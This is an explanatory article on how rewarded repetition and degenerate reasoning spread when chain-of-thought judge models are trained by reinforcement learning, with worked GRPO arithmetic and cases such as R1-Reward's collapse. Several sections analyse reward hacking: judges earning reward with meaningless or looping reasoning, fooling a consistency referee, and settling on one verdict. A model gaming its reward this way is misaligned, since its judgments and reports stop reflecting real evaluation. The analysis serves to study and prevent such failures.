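# How repeated tokens in chain-of-thought judgments can destabilise reinforcement learning

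## How training on written judgments works, and how a rewarded repetition spreads

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward rule scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over the next token.

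Language models now do much of the scoring as well. A judge is a language model that reads a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict, such as "A is better" or a mark out of ten. Many judges write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the verdict.

This kind of training can go wrong through repetition. If a response that mostly repeats one phrase happens to get a high reward, the optimiser makes such responses more likely. The next batch then contains more of them, and their share grows if they keep being rewarded. Eventually the policy's text may become almost wholly predictable or close to random, and the reward gained during the run may collapse. No single published run appears to show this whole sequence in a judge. The evidence comes from runs that each show part of it and differ in what they trained and what they rewarded. But these runs use mostly the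 same training methods, and much of what can go wrong can be seen from the arithmetic.

### Where the judge stands

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe for training a judge. Each example has a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the better one. The judge picks criteria and applies them in writing, then gives its verdict, A or B, as the last token. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

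That reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a careful comparison that ends in "A" receives the same reward as three thousand copies of the word "the" that end in "A". Since there are only two verdicts, a blind guess matches the label about half the time, so worthless reasoning can still receive a fair amount of reward.

In that set-up, the judge is the policy. In the other, the judge scores essays, proofs or code written by a different model, and the scores serve as the reward for training that model. Any repetition is then in the answers, and it spreads only if the judge overrates answers that contain it. The same judge can be the policy first and supply rewards later, since developers train judges partly to use them as reward models.

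The fix depends on whether the judge is the policy being trained or the source of the reward. When the judge is the policy, the weak point is a reward rule that ignores everything before the verdict. When the judge supplies the reward, the weak point is how it scores bad text, because even a sound training algorithm will make whatever the judge overrates more common.

### From rollouts to an update

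A rollout is one complete response that the policy samples during training. Most of the runs in question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, or a close relative. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

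Here $\mu$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. If a judge reasons well for two hundred tokens, repeats itself for two thousand and then gives the right verdict, the update reinforces the repetition as much as the good reasoning.

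Two mechanisms limit how far an update can go. The first, clipping, comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm GRPO is based on. For each token, the trainer divides the new probability by the probability at sampling time. With the customary setting of 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once a favoured token's ratio passes 1.2. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates how this restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token at probability 0.01 reaches its ceiling at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 1. Clipping slows the spread of a rewarded oddity but doesn't prevent it, because the limit resets with every new batch of rollouts. If a rare token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it goes from 1% to above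 50% in 22 batches.

The other restraint is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. The standard form of GRPO puts this penalty directly in the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but many recent runs leave it out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning. A learned reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, so it helps to keep the policy close to the reference model, whereas a rule that checks answers stays accurate wherever the policy goes. By that reasoning, a team training a judge can justify dropping the penalty, because matching a verdict against a label is a rule. When the judge scores another model's answers, it is a learned reward, so the case for keeping the penalty fully applies.

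The quantity to watch in all this is policy entropy, the average uncertainty of the next-token distribution. For one distribution with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats and the next token is nearly certain. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4$, about 1.39 nats, the most that four tokens allow. A real vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 11.9, and text at that level would be pure noise.

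Independent samples from a low-entropy distribution are likely to be the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* that two independent draws from a distribution with entropy $H$ coincide with probability at least $e^{-H}$. For the confident toy distribution, that bound is 0.85 and the true probability is 0.94; for the even one, both are 0.25. The same effect over whole rollouts is why entropy collapse, a fall of policy entropy to near zero, leaves a group of eight responses almost identical. Entropy collapse differs from degenerate repetition, where one response repeats itself. A policy can give the same sensible paragraph every time, or loop in a different way on every attempt.

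### One repetitive rollout in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a prompt. Seven are ordinary and receive a reward of 0. The eighth repeats a phrase for most of its length and, because of a fault in the reward, receives 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7/64}$, or 0.331. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the same standard deviation for one success in eight. The repetitive rollout therefore gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331$, about +2.65, and each ordinary one gets about -0.38.

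If the fault is a hundred times smaller, the repetitive rollout earns a stray 0.01 and the other seven still earn 0. The mean falls to 0.00125 and the standard deviation to 0.00331, but the advantages are still +2.65 and -0.38 because dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale of the reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a slightly different implementation, which uses the unbiased standard deviation and adds a constant of $10^{-6}$ to it. This gives advantages of +2.47 and -0.35. The constant starts to matter only when the stray reward is around a millionth.

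The result holds only if the rewards in the group don't otherwise differ. If four of the eight rollouts earn 1 for a correct answer and a wrong, repetitive one earns the extra 0.01, the repetitive rollout's advantage is -0.98, compared with -1.00 for the other wrong rollouts, so the bonus has little effect. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same hazard for rewards that combine correctness with length or format terms: when every rollout in a group is right, or every one is wrong, the auxiliary terms alone determine the advantage and can lead to reward hacking.

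Groups often tie on the main reward, at least in mathematics. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, took 215,608 problems with known solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. With a clean binary reward, those groups contribute nothing to the update. If the reward also includes a small term that correlates with repetition, only that term would affect the update in those groups. Judges may tie more or less often than mathematics solvers do, but easy pairs that every rollout gets right would produce ties.

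Liu, Chen and their co-authors proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that drops the division. In the 0.01 example, it leaves advantages of +0.00875 and -0.00125, so a small fault in the reward stays small, but it does not shrink a full-sized fault.

### How a small share grows

One group shows which way training pushes the policy. To see what happens over a run, we can model the policy as writing a repetitive rollout with probability $p$ and an ordinary one otherwise. Only repetitive rollouts earn the bonus. Training acts on the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The following derivation applies to this simplified policy and is not a measurement of a language model.

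Bay and Yearick proved that, for rewards with two values, the GRPO update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a direction, the one that separates rewarded rollouts from unrewarded ones. In the two-mode policy the direction is simply "more repetition" and has length one. As the group gets large, the expected push on the log-odds tends to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same square root by taking the two advantages, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure, and weighting them by how often each occurs. When rewarded rollouts are rare, each gets a very large advantage, but their low frequency more than offsets it, so their weighted contribution is small.

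Small groups weaken the early push further because, while $p$ is small, most groups of eight contain no repetitive rollout and so cannot reinforce repetition. The figures below come from Bay and Yearick's exact sum for finite groups.

| Repetitive share $p$ | Groups of eight with no repetitive rollout | Push, very large groups | Push, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.032 | 0.003 |
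| 1% | 92% | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.218 | 0.117 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.400 | 0.337 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.500 | 0.464 |

The push acts on the log-odds, and a given shift in log-odds moves $p$ very little while $p$ is near zero, so $p$ itself accelerates even more sharply. One unit of training is the amount that would shift the log-odds by 1 under a push of 1. With very large groups, going from 0.1% to 1% takes 43 units, from 1% to 10% takes 14, and from 10% to 50% takes 5. With groups of eight, the same three stages take roughly 340, 37 and 6. A plot of the share of repetitive rollouts would look flat for most of the run and then rise steeply, although the reward never changed.

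A real run would differ from this analysis in several ways. Bay and Yearick left out clipping and the KL penalty. They checked their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable number in place of a network, and they name a full language-model run as the natural next test. AdamW, the optimiser used in the *DAPO* runs and many others, rescales gradients by their recent size, so only the general shape of the timings above is reliable. A network also shares its weights across prompts, so repetition that the reward favours on one prompt can spread to others, which would probably shorten the slow early phase. Finally, learning doesn't depend on a rare repetitive rollout appearing in one particular prompt's group, because each batch contains many groups. At a share of 0.1%, a batch of *DAPO*'s size (512 prompts with 16 rollouts each) would contain about eight repetitive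 rollouts, each with an advantage of up to +3.9 if it alone in its group earned the reward.

The assumption that only repetition earns anything is the strongest one, and for a judge in training it is usually false. Let repetitive rollouts match the label with probability $a$ and ordinary ones with probability $b$. By the same derivation the push in large groups becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

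where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the rewards for that prompt. A judge that loops and then guesses has $a = 0.5$. If ordinary reasoning is right 70% of the time and $p$ is 5%, the push is about -0.02, so training slowly removes the loops. Individual loops still end in lucky guesses and still receive positive advantages; they just lose on average. The sign flips on pairs where ordinary reasoning misleads. With $b = 0.3$ the push is +0.02, because a coin toss beats bad judgment. Even then it is ten times weaker than the 0.218 in the table.

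So a pure verdict reward only weakly reinforces repetition in a judge that beats chance. Repetition can take over only if something else favours it: systematically wrong labels, a bonus for length or format, or a reward source that marks repetitive text as good. A degenerate rollout rewarded as correct is a pseudo-positive sample, and frequent pseudo-positives bring $a$ close to 1.

### What length does to the weight

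Repetitive rollouts tend to be long because a loop often runs until it hits the length limit. How much a long rollout counts depends on an easily overlooked detail of the loss.

The original GRPO averages the loss within each response and then across responses, so every response has equal weight, whatever its length. *DAPO* popularised averaging over all tokens in the group at once, which makes a response's weight proportional to its length. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes this per-token version as widely adopted, citing the training libraries TRL, verl and slime.

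Suppose the repetitive rollout in the group of eight is 8,000 tokens long and the seven ordinary ones are 400 tokens each. Averaging per response gives the repetitive rollout 12.5% of the total weight, and each of its tokens counts a twentieth as much as a token in an ordinary response. Averaging per token gives it 74% of the weight, because it contains 8,000 of the 10,800 tokens.

Whether per-response or per-token averaging is safer depends entirely on the sign of the advantage. *DAPO* switched to per-token averaging to punish repetition. It reports that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, which per-response averaging penalised too weakly, so entropy and response length both climbed. Liu, Chen and their co-authors describe the same bias, in which the original loss punishes long wrong answers less than short ones. The switch raised *DAPO*'s score on a mathematics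 competition only from 41 to 42, but the paper credits it with steadier training.

All of this assumes that the reward marks the repetitive samples as wrong. If it marks them as right, the same averaging multiplies their weight by about six in the example above. No run in *DAPO* tested this case, but it follows from the formula. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) contains a milder sign of the same tendency. Its per-token loss consistently produced longer responses than GRPO's, and the extra length did not reliably improve accuracy.

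### Why a loop keeps going

A model generates a rollout one token at a time, and once it starts repeating itself, it becomes more likely to keep doing so. This is true even before any reinforcement learning.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems that provoke loops, including long divisions, square roots to many digits and logical paradoxes. They then examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as it looped. When a loop began, the probability of the top token jumped and the entropy dropped towards zero. The internal activations for the same token in successive cycles became almost identical, with a cosine similarity near 1.0. They attribute the loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next. Most of the weight goes to the start of the text and to the most recent stretch. Once repeated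 text fills the recent stretch, it receives even more attention, which makes the same tokens more likely to appear again. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probability distribution, reduced the loops but did not remove them.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) treats entering a loop and staying in one as separate events. It bounds the chance of a badly repetitive text by the risk of entering a loop multiplied by $\rho^{\ell}$, where $\rho$ is the highest probability of staying in the loop for one more step and $\ell$ is the number of steps it takes for repetition to dominate the text. Over 50 steps, $\rho^{\ell}$ is about 0.5% when $\rho$ is 0.9, but about 60% when $\rho$ is 0.99, so a small rise in confidence inside the loop can make a brief repetition much more likely to take over the text. Entry can depend on just a few tokens. Changing two tokens at the point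 of onset, using the model's own top two candidates, cut the share of repetitive texts from 26.6% to 10.8% when the model always took its most likely token, and from 5.9% to 0.7% when it sampled.

The 5.9% figure comes from an ordinary Llama model continuing encyclopedia text, so it is weak evidence about any particular judge. Still, it suggests that the starting share of repetitive rollouts need not be as low as one in a thousand. In the table above, the slow phase is mostly over once the share reaches 5%.

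In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) point to hard-to-learn steps as a reason models enter loops. They trained small networks to walk through a graph towards a goal. In the training data, the walk moved forward with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction, the network could not tell the correct way forward from four others, so it split the 0.7 among all five, giving each about 0.14. Returning to the start kept its probability of 0.3 and became the most likely move. A network that always takes the most likely move will therefore keep going back and forth between the start and the junction. Similarly, a model generating text may restate the question because that is easier than taking the next real step. A judge given two long proofs might list the criteria again for the same reason, but this is a guess,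 since Pipis and colleagues tested mathematics and science questions, not judgments.

In their comparison of two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, both looped about equally often, though only one had gone through a light round of reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't spread loops unless the reward favours them.

When a loop is rewarded, the update raises the probability of each sampled token, but not equally. For a token with probability $\pi$, the gradient on its own score is proportional to $1-\pi$. This is 0.99 at the entrance to the loop, where a token might have probability 0.01, and 0.001 deep inside, where the probability might be 0.999. A thousand of these repeated tokens together contribute about as much as the one at the entrance. Rewarding a loop therefore makes the model more likely both to enter it and to stay in it, and the effect on staying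 compounds.

By the same arithmetic, the KL penalty is weaker than it looks. The reference model also falls into loops, so once the repetition is under way it will probably assign the next repeated token a probability close to the policy's own. If the two probabilities are, say, 0.99 and 0.999, the penalty for that token is about 0.009 nats. The penalty is noticeable only at the token that starts the repetition. If training has raised that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty there is 3.9 nats, but it applies only once. Over a rollout of 8,000 tokens, the average penalty stays below 0.01 nats per token. These probabilities are again assumed, and the penalty would be larger if the reference model rarely looped.

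### The entropy puzzle

The account above predicts that rewarding loops should lower policy entropy. Suppose ordinary text in some run has an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token and looping text 0.01. In the group of eight where 74% of the tokens belong to one long loop, the average is 0.14. If every rollout loops, it approaches 0.01. Hong and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on verdicts also tends to lower entropy by itself, and *DAPO* reports a rapid entropy collapse in its first runs without mentioning loops. The expected result is a policy that keeps writing the same text, with a flat reward and nothing left to learn from.

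Yet repetition and rising entropy do occur together. In *DAPO*, the long samples that contained repeated words also contained gibberish, and entropy rose when the loss penalised these samples too weakly. Lee and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that text degenerates when a model is either too uncertain or too confident. Even in the loops that Duan and colleagues studied, the text fills with words like "But" and "Wait", where many continuations are possible, just before the model begins to repeat whole sentences. Entropy drops only once the repetition sets in.

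A reward for low-entropy loops and an entropy explosion could occur in the same run for several reasons. The reward may mainly reinforce the disordered text around the loops, and the loops along with it. Or the loops may take over first, and entropy may explode later, when the reward starts to penalise them and the updates move probability from the few tokens that held it to thousands that the policy had hardly ever used. Or entropy may rise first for an unrelated reason, and the repeated words may follow from that. Average entropy can't distinguish these explanations because it mixes tokens inside the loops with tokens outside them. To distinguish them, we can check whether the reward for repetitive rollouts, their share of the batch or the entropy moved first.

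## Training a judge by reinforcement learning, and how the R1-Reward runs failed

A judge can become more repetitive during training only if repetitive reasoning receives a higher reward than ordinary reasoning. This depends on the reward rule, which differs between published judges.

### The rewards of J1 and JudgeLRM

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to judge which of two answers to a question is better. The judge writes out its thoughts before giving a verdict. To get labels without human raters, the team built pairs in which one answer was worse by design. For 17,000 prompts from real chats, a model produced the worse answer by distorting the question and answering the distorted version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that did not match the known solution. The team trained the judges with GRPO,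 using a basic reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so J1 also has a stricter rule that shows the judge each pair in both orders and gives a reward of 1 only if it gets both right. A judge that guesses, saying "A" with probability $q$ whatever it reads, gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, so its average reward is at most 0.25. With both orders in the training data, the same judge would average 0.5 under the basic reward.

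*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale. Its judge reasons first, then gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The judge earns 2 points if its marks put the answers in the right order and loses 1.5 if they don't. It earns up to 1 more point if its marks match or nearly match the reference marks, and a bonus of 0.2 if it separates the two answers at least as widely as the reference does. It also earns 1 point for correct formatting and loses 1 for badly broken formatting.

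None of these terms depends on what the reasoning contains. A judge could fill its reasoning section with one repeated word, close the section properly, guess the order and still average $1 + (2-1.5)/2$, or 1.25 points, before any bonus for the marks. That bonus is harder to earn by guessing, because two marks from 1 to 10 allow a hundred combinations. When Chen and colleagues removed it along with the 0.2 bonus, the judge's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on a human-labelled test fell from 75.05 to 70.36.

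Chen and colleagues also tried adding a reward of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, whatever its content, and deducting 1 for hitting the length limit. F1 fell to 71.34, though they don't mention any repetition.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so none of these rewards can single out the words that decided the verdict. There may be few such words. In 102 judgments by a 30-billion-parameter model, Hong and colleagues found that the passages naming and defining the criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens, and the names alone made up only 0.4%.

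### When a coin toss beats reasoning

The argument that judges are especially exposed is an inference from these reward rules, not a measurement from any run.

Suppose real reasoning leads the judge to the right verdict on some pair only 40% of the time, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more convincing. Meaningless text with a random verdict is right half the time, so its raw expected reward is 0.1 higher. This pushes the judge only weakly towards repetition, raising the log-odds of repetition by about 0.01 when 5% of rollouts are repetitive.

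Random guesses are much less likely to be correct in open-ended mathematics. In a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random guess is right about once in a thousand attempts. Even on a problem that the model solves only once in a hundred attempts, reasoning succeeds ten times as often as guessing.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this contrast. It compares how often models reach the right result by bad reasoning in the two kinds of task. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this almost never happened. When judging pairs of answers, models often chose the right one but gave a flawed critique. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the one human annotators wrote, so these were probably readable judgments that gave the wrong reasons. The finding supports the claim that a judge can be right without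 good reasoning, but it doesn't show that a judge can be right when its reasoning is gibberish.

The test results for J1 give a hint of how common pairs are on which reasoning does worse than a coin toss. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better answer 50.1% of the time on a set of programming problems, 51.4% on a set of science questions and 62.9% on mathematics. An average of 50.1% means that any pairs the model usually gets right are offset by others it usually gets wrong. On another benchmark, where Whitehouse and colleagues required the right verdict with the answers in both orders, the same model scored 32.3% before training and 42.0% after, against at most 25% for blind guessing. The training pairs were probably easier than these test sets, since the worse answer in each training pair had a built-in fault.

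Repetition can do better than reasoning on some pairs and still do worse over a whole run, though. If a judge is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, repetition loses an average of 0.125 per rollout. To gain from repetition, the judge would have to reason on the easy pairs and repeat itself on the hard ones. It could do this because it reads the pair before it writes anything, but this habit is more complicated to learn than repeating itself everywhere.

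Repetitive rollouts also have to finish before the length limit, because those that don't never state a verdict and earn nothing. If a share $f$ of them finish, and those are right half the time, repetitive rollouts are right only $f/2$ of the time overall. On the pair where reasoning is right 40% of the time, more than 80% of repetitive rollouts would have to finish for repetition to do better than reasoning.

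Under a pure verdict reward, a judge that gains nothing from reasoning does better by skipping it than by repeating itself, because an empty reasoning section leaves the same chance of a lucky guess and the response always finishes. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes such a case, in which guessing the label earned at least as much reward as reasoning towards it. After about 70 steps, the average response length dropped sharply and the reasoning shrank towards nothing. Repetition becomes the better option only if the reward also favours producing text, as the 120-token bonus in JudgeLRM did.

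### The collapse at step 150

No known first-hand report shows a judge's reasoning filling with repeated tokens during training, along with the entropy and reward curves. The closest case is in *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

The R1-Reward judge compares two answers to a question, usually about an image. It writes its comparison between two tags, then outputs 1 or 2 for the better answer, and cannot declare a tie. The team started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that can read images. They collected 200,000 labelled pairs, had GPT-4o write a comparison for each, and fine-tuned the model on the results before any reinforcement learning.

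For reinforcement learning, the team kept only the pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged at least once. These pairs are harder, so the model has more to learn from them. They are also riskier by the coin-toss argument, because this filter favours pairs on which plausible reasoning leads to the wrong verdict. The paper doesn't give the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these pairs, so it's hard to say how much this risk mattered. The team also set the KL penalty to 0 at the start.

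The baseline algorithm was Reinforce++, a relative of PPO that normalises advantages across the whole batch, whereas GRPO normalises them within the group of responses to each prompt. The run collapsed around step 150. The loss became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), responses grew to the length limit, and the output consisted "entirely of garbled text".

The paper describes the text only with that phrase and prints no sample, so "garbled" could mean one token repeated thousands of times, random characters or a mixture. The published curves show the policy loss and the response length, but not entropy or reward. The reward must have collapsed as well, because a response that is garbled from start to finish contains no verdict to reward. The case therefore shows a judge that ended up producing maximum-length nonsense, but readers can only infer whether the nonsense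 was repetitive and whether the reward had ever favoured it.

Zhang and colleagues blame two weaknesses in the arithmetic. One is a gap in PPO's clipping, which limits how much the objective can gain from a favoured token but doesn't limit the loss on a disfavoured one. The loss for a token with probability ratio $r$ and advantage $A$ is

$$-\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

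R1-Reward gives the example of a token with a log-probability of -10 when the policy sampled it and -0.1 at the time of the update. Its probability rose from 0.005% to 90%, a ratio of about 19,930. If the advantage is +1, clipping holds the loss at -1.2 and the token has no further effect on the weights. If the advantage is -1, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the loss is 19,930.4 and this one token can outweigh everything else in the batch.

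These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the crashed run. Zhang and colleagues say that such ratios become more likely when a team drops the KL penalty and makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts. A rise in the token's probability from 0.005% to 90% within one batch is still extreme. Reward for the token itself could hardly cause it, since clipping removes the incentive once the ratio passes 1.2. Updates to other tokens would have to raise the probability through the shared weights, or something would already have to be badly wrong.

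The other weakness is in the normalisation. A verdict has only two possible values, so the task becomes easy and most of a batch may eventually be right. In a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0, the 0 gets an advantage of -15.96. In general, one odd reward among $n$ gets an advantage of size $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of eight. It would be very rare for a looping response that happened to be right to get almost +16, because every other response in the batch would have to fail, and a judge that can guess is right about half the time.

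Both weaknesses mainly produce oversized penalties. These could spread probability over rarely used tokens, which would raise entropy and might produce incoherent text. On this reading, the R1-Reward runs collapsed because training penalised some rollouts too strongly, and it need not have rewarded repetition. The NaN may also have come first and caused the garbled text, because a network can't write anything sensible once its weights contain undefined values. The paper doesn't say whether the garbled text appeared before or after the loss failed.

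Separately from the crash, the team often saw reasoning that contradicted the verdict. The judge would conclude that response 2 was better and then output 1. If 1 was the right label, the update reinforced the whole contradictory rollout. Zhang and colleagues warn that a judge trained this way might learn to treat its reasoning as irrelevant, or even fill it with repetitive content or random noise. The paper does not report observing such repetition in a judge, and this warning is the closest it comes to describing it.

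### What the repairs change

The team's replacement algorithm, StableReinforce, has separate fixes for the loss and the normalisation. Pre-clipping limits the probability ratio to between 0.001 and 1,000 before the loss calculation. In the published code, a token outside that range also stops contributing to the gradient, so the token with a ratio of 19,930 no longer affects the weight update. The limit is loose enough that another token in the same example, with a ratio of 134 and an advantage of -0.5, keeps its loss of 67.1.

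The three-sigma filter sets any advantage above 3 or below -3 to zero. In the batch with 255 successes, it zeroes the advantage of the one failure, while the successes keep their small positive advantages. With a plain reward of 0 or 1, the filter starts to remove failures once more than 90% of the batch is right. Above that level, a rollout with nonsense reasoning would not be penalised for a wrong verdict, but would still be slightly reinforced if its verdict happened to be right. The filter would do nothing in GRPO with groups of eight, where no advantage can exceed 2.65 in magnitude.

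The consistency reward deals with the contradictory reasoning. A second Qwen model reads each rollout and checks whether the verdict follows from the comparison. The total is

$$R = R_{\text{result}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Because the consistency term multiplies the result, a wrong verdict gets no reward for being consistent. The formula also changes the coin-toss calculation. The table gives expected rewards for the pair on which reasoning is right 40% of the time, assuming that ordinary reasoning always agrees with its verdict. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper.

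| Rollout | Verdict reward only | Reward with consistency and format |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Meaningless text, random verdict | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "Response 2 is better" over and over, or the same with 1, then the matching verdict | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Loop that hits the length limit | 0 | 0 |

Meaningless text now earns less reward than ordinary reasoning, except on pairs where reasoning is right less than a third of the time. But a judge that picks a side at random and repeats its conclusion until it answers is perfectly consistent, so it would earn the most reward. A good referee might give such a rollout no credit, though the instruction to check consistency doesn't require that. The referee is also a model, so the policy could learn to fool it, as happened to the fixed judge in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

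*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter reward. The judge lists its reasons, and a score measures how well they match the reasons people gave, with more credit for putting the matching ones early. That score multiplies the verdict reward. A right verdict with no matching reason earns 0, so the judge can no longer earn half a point on average by guessing. However, every training pair needs reasons from a person as well as a label.

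StableReinforce trained without a crash and reached 71.92% on VL-Reward Bench, a test for judges that read images. The fine-tuned model it started from scored 64.80%. Average response length fell by about 15% relative to the base model, whereas the crashed run ended with responses at the length limit. The score was 68.96% without the advantage filter and 67.36% without pre-clipping. Both runs were less stable but still produced a usable judge, so removing either component alone doesn't seem enough to cause the collapse, at least in this set-up. Zhang and colleagues report "significant hallucination" when they removed the consistency reward, but give no score for that run. They also don't say whether the crashed baseline used the consistency reward, which makes it harder to isolate the cause.

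### Judges that settle on one verdict

The coin toss assumes that the two verdicts are equally common in the labels. Zhang and colleagues ensured this by shuffling the answers, but in other tasks one verdict is more common from the start.

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to check individual steps of mathematical solutions. To label a step, they had a model continue the solution from that point 16 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. Their simplest labelling rule marked 70.2% of the steps as correct. A judge that always says "correct" therefore earns an average reward of 0.702 per rollout, whatever its reasoning contains. A judge that uses ordinary reasoning must be right more than 70% of the time to outperform one with empty reasoning, compared with more than 50% if the labels were balanced.

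In early experiments, the team saw models degenerate in this way, meaning that they called nearly every step correct, not that they repeated words. The team fixed this by discarding examples of the more common label until both were equally frequent. Without this step, the 7-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 on a benchmark that combines accuracy on sound and faulty solutions. It recognised correct steps better but missed many more errors. Even a small imbalance can do harm. This comparison used a different labelling rule, which marked only 56.5% of steps as correct in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

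The same team also ran into entropy collapse. Entropy fell quickly, especially in the larger model, until all four rollouts for a prompt often ended in the same verdict, which left the judge nothing to learn from that prompt. If each rollout gives the favoured verdict 95% of the time, all four agree in 81% of groups, compared with 12.5% when both verdicts are equally likely. Progress stopped after about 200 steps. Xiong and colleagues then raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, so that rare tokens could gain probability faster, and trained for 800 steps.

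They published reward, entropy and length curves for runs with and without this change, and R1-Reward did not. But their judge did not fill its reasoning with repeated text. Its reward also had no length or format bonus. In groups where the responses otherwise tied, such a bonus would have been the only thing left to learn from.

### Loops before any reinforcement learning

A reward can reinforce repetition only if some rollouts are already repetitive, as some judges' rollouts are. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had off-the-shelf reasoning models check mathematical solutions step by step. Some got stuck trying one way after another to verify the same solution. Others repeated themselves or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. Many of these judgments contained no verdict that a program could extract.

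For one model with 14 billion parameters, accurate judgments mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens. Inaccurate ones were spread over all lengths, with a spike between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. This spike suggests that many judges that start looping never reach a verdict. If so, a reward based only on the verdict would count these judgments as failures, and reinforcement learning should make such loops rarer. Shorter loops are more worrying because they end early enough for the judge to guess a verdict, which could earn the reward.

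Khalifa and colleagues mostly removed the problem without reinforcement learning. They collected 1,000 judgments that had the right format, agreed with the known label at every step and stayed under a length limit, then fine-tuned the models on them. Afterwards, the 14-billion-parameter judge wrote judgments of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the F1 score of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose by more than 70 points. Unusable judgments became rarer in every model except the largest, QwQ-32B, where they became slightly more common. Khalifa and colleagues didn't then train these judges by reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the loops would have come back.

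Another option is to charge for repetition directly. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVL-Guard*, trained a model to reason about whether news items, images and videos are real or fake. Their reward includes a penalty to prevent "degenerate generation loops". It is based on the share of distinct three-token sequences in the response:

$$R_{\text{rep}} = -\left(1 - \frac{\text{distinct sequences}}{\text{all sequences}}\right)$$

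Three thousand copies of "the" contain 2,998 such sequences, all the same, so the penalty is almost -1. If a judge's verdict earned a reward of 0 or 1, this penalty would cancel the reward for a lucky guess. On the pair where reasoning is right 40% of the time, the loop's expected reward would drop from 0.5 to -0.5.

The protection is weaker in OmniVL-Guard itself. The main reward for real-or-fake verdicts is the model's raw score for the right label, before conversion to a probability, and this score has no upper limit. If repetitive text raised it by more than 1, repetition would still increase the total reward. Shen and colleagues don't describe a collapse or the loops that led them to add the penalty, so readers can't tell from their work how much this precaution helped.

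## Repetitive answers marked correct, and a collapse within five updates

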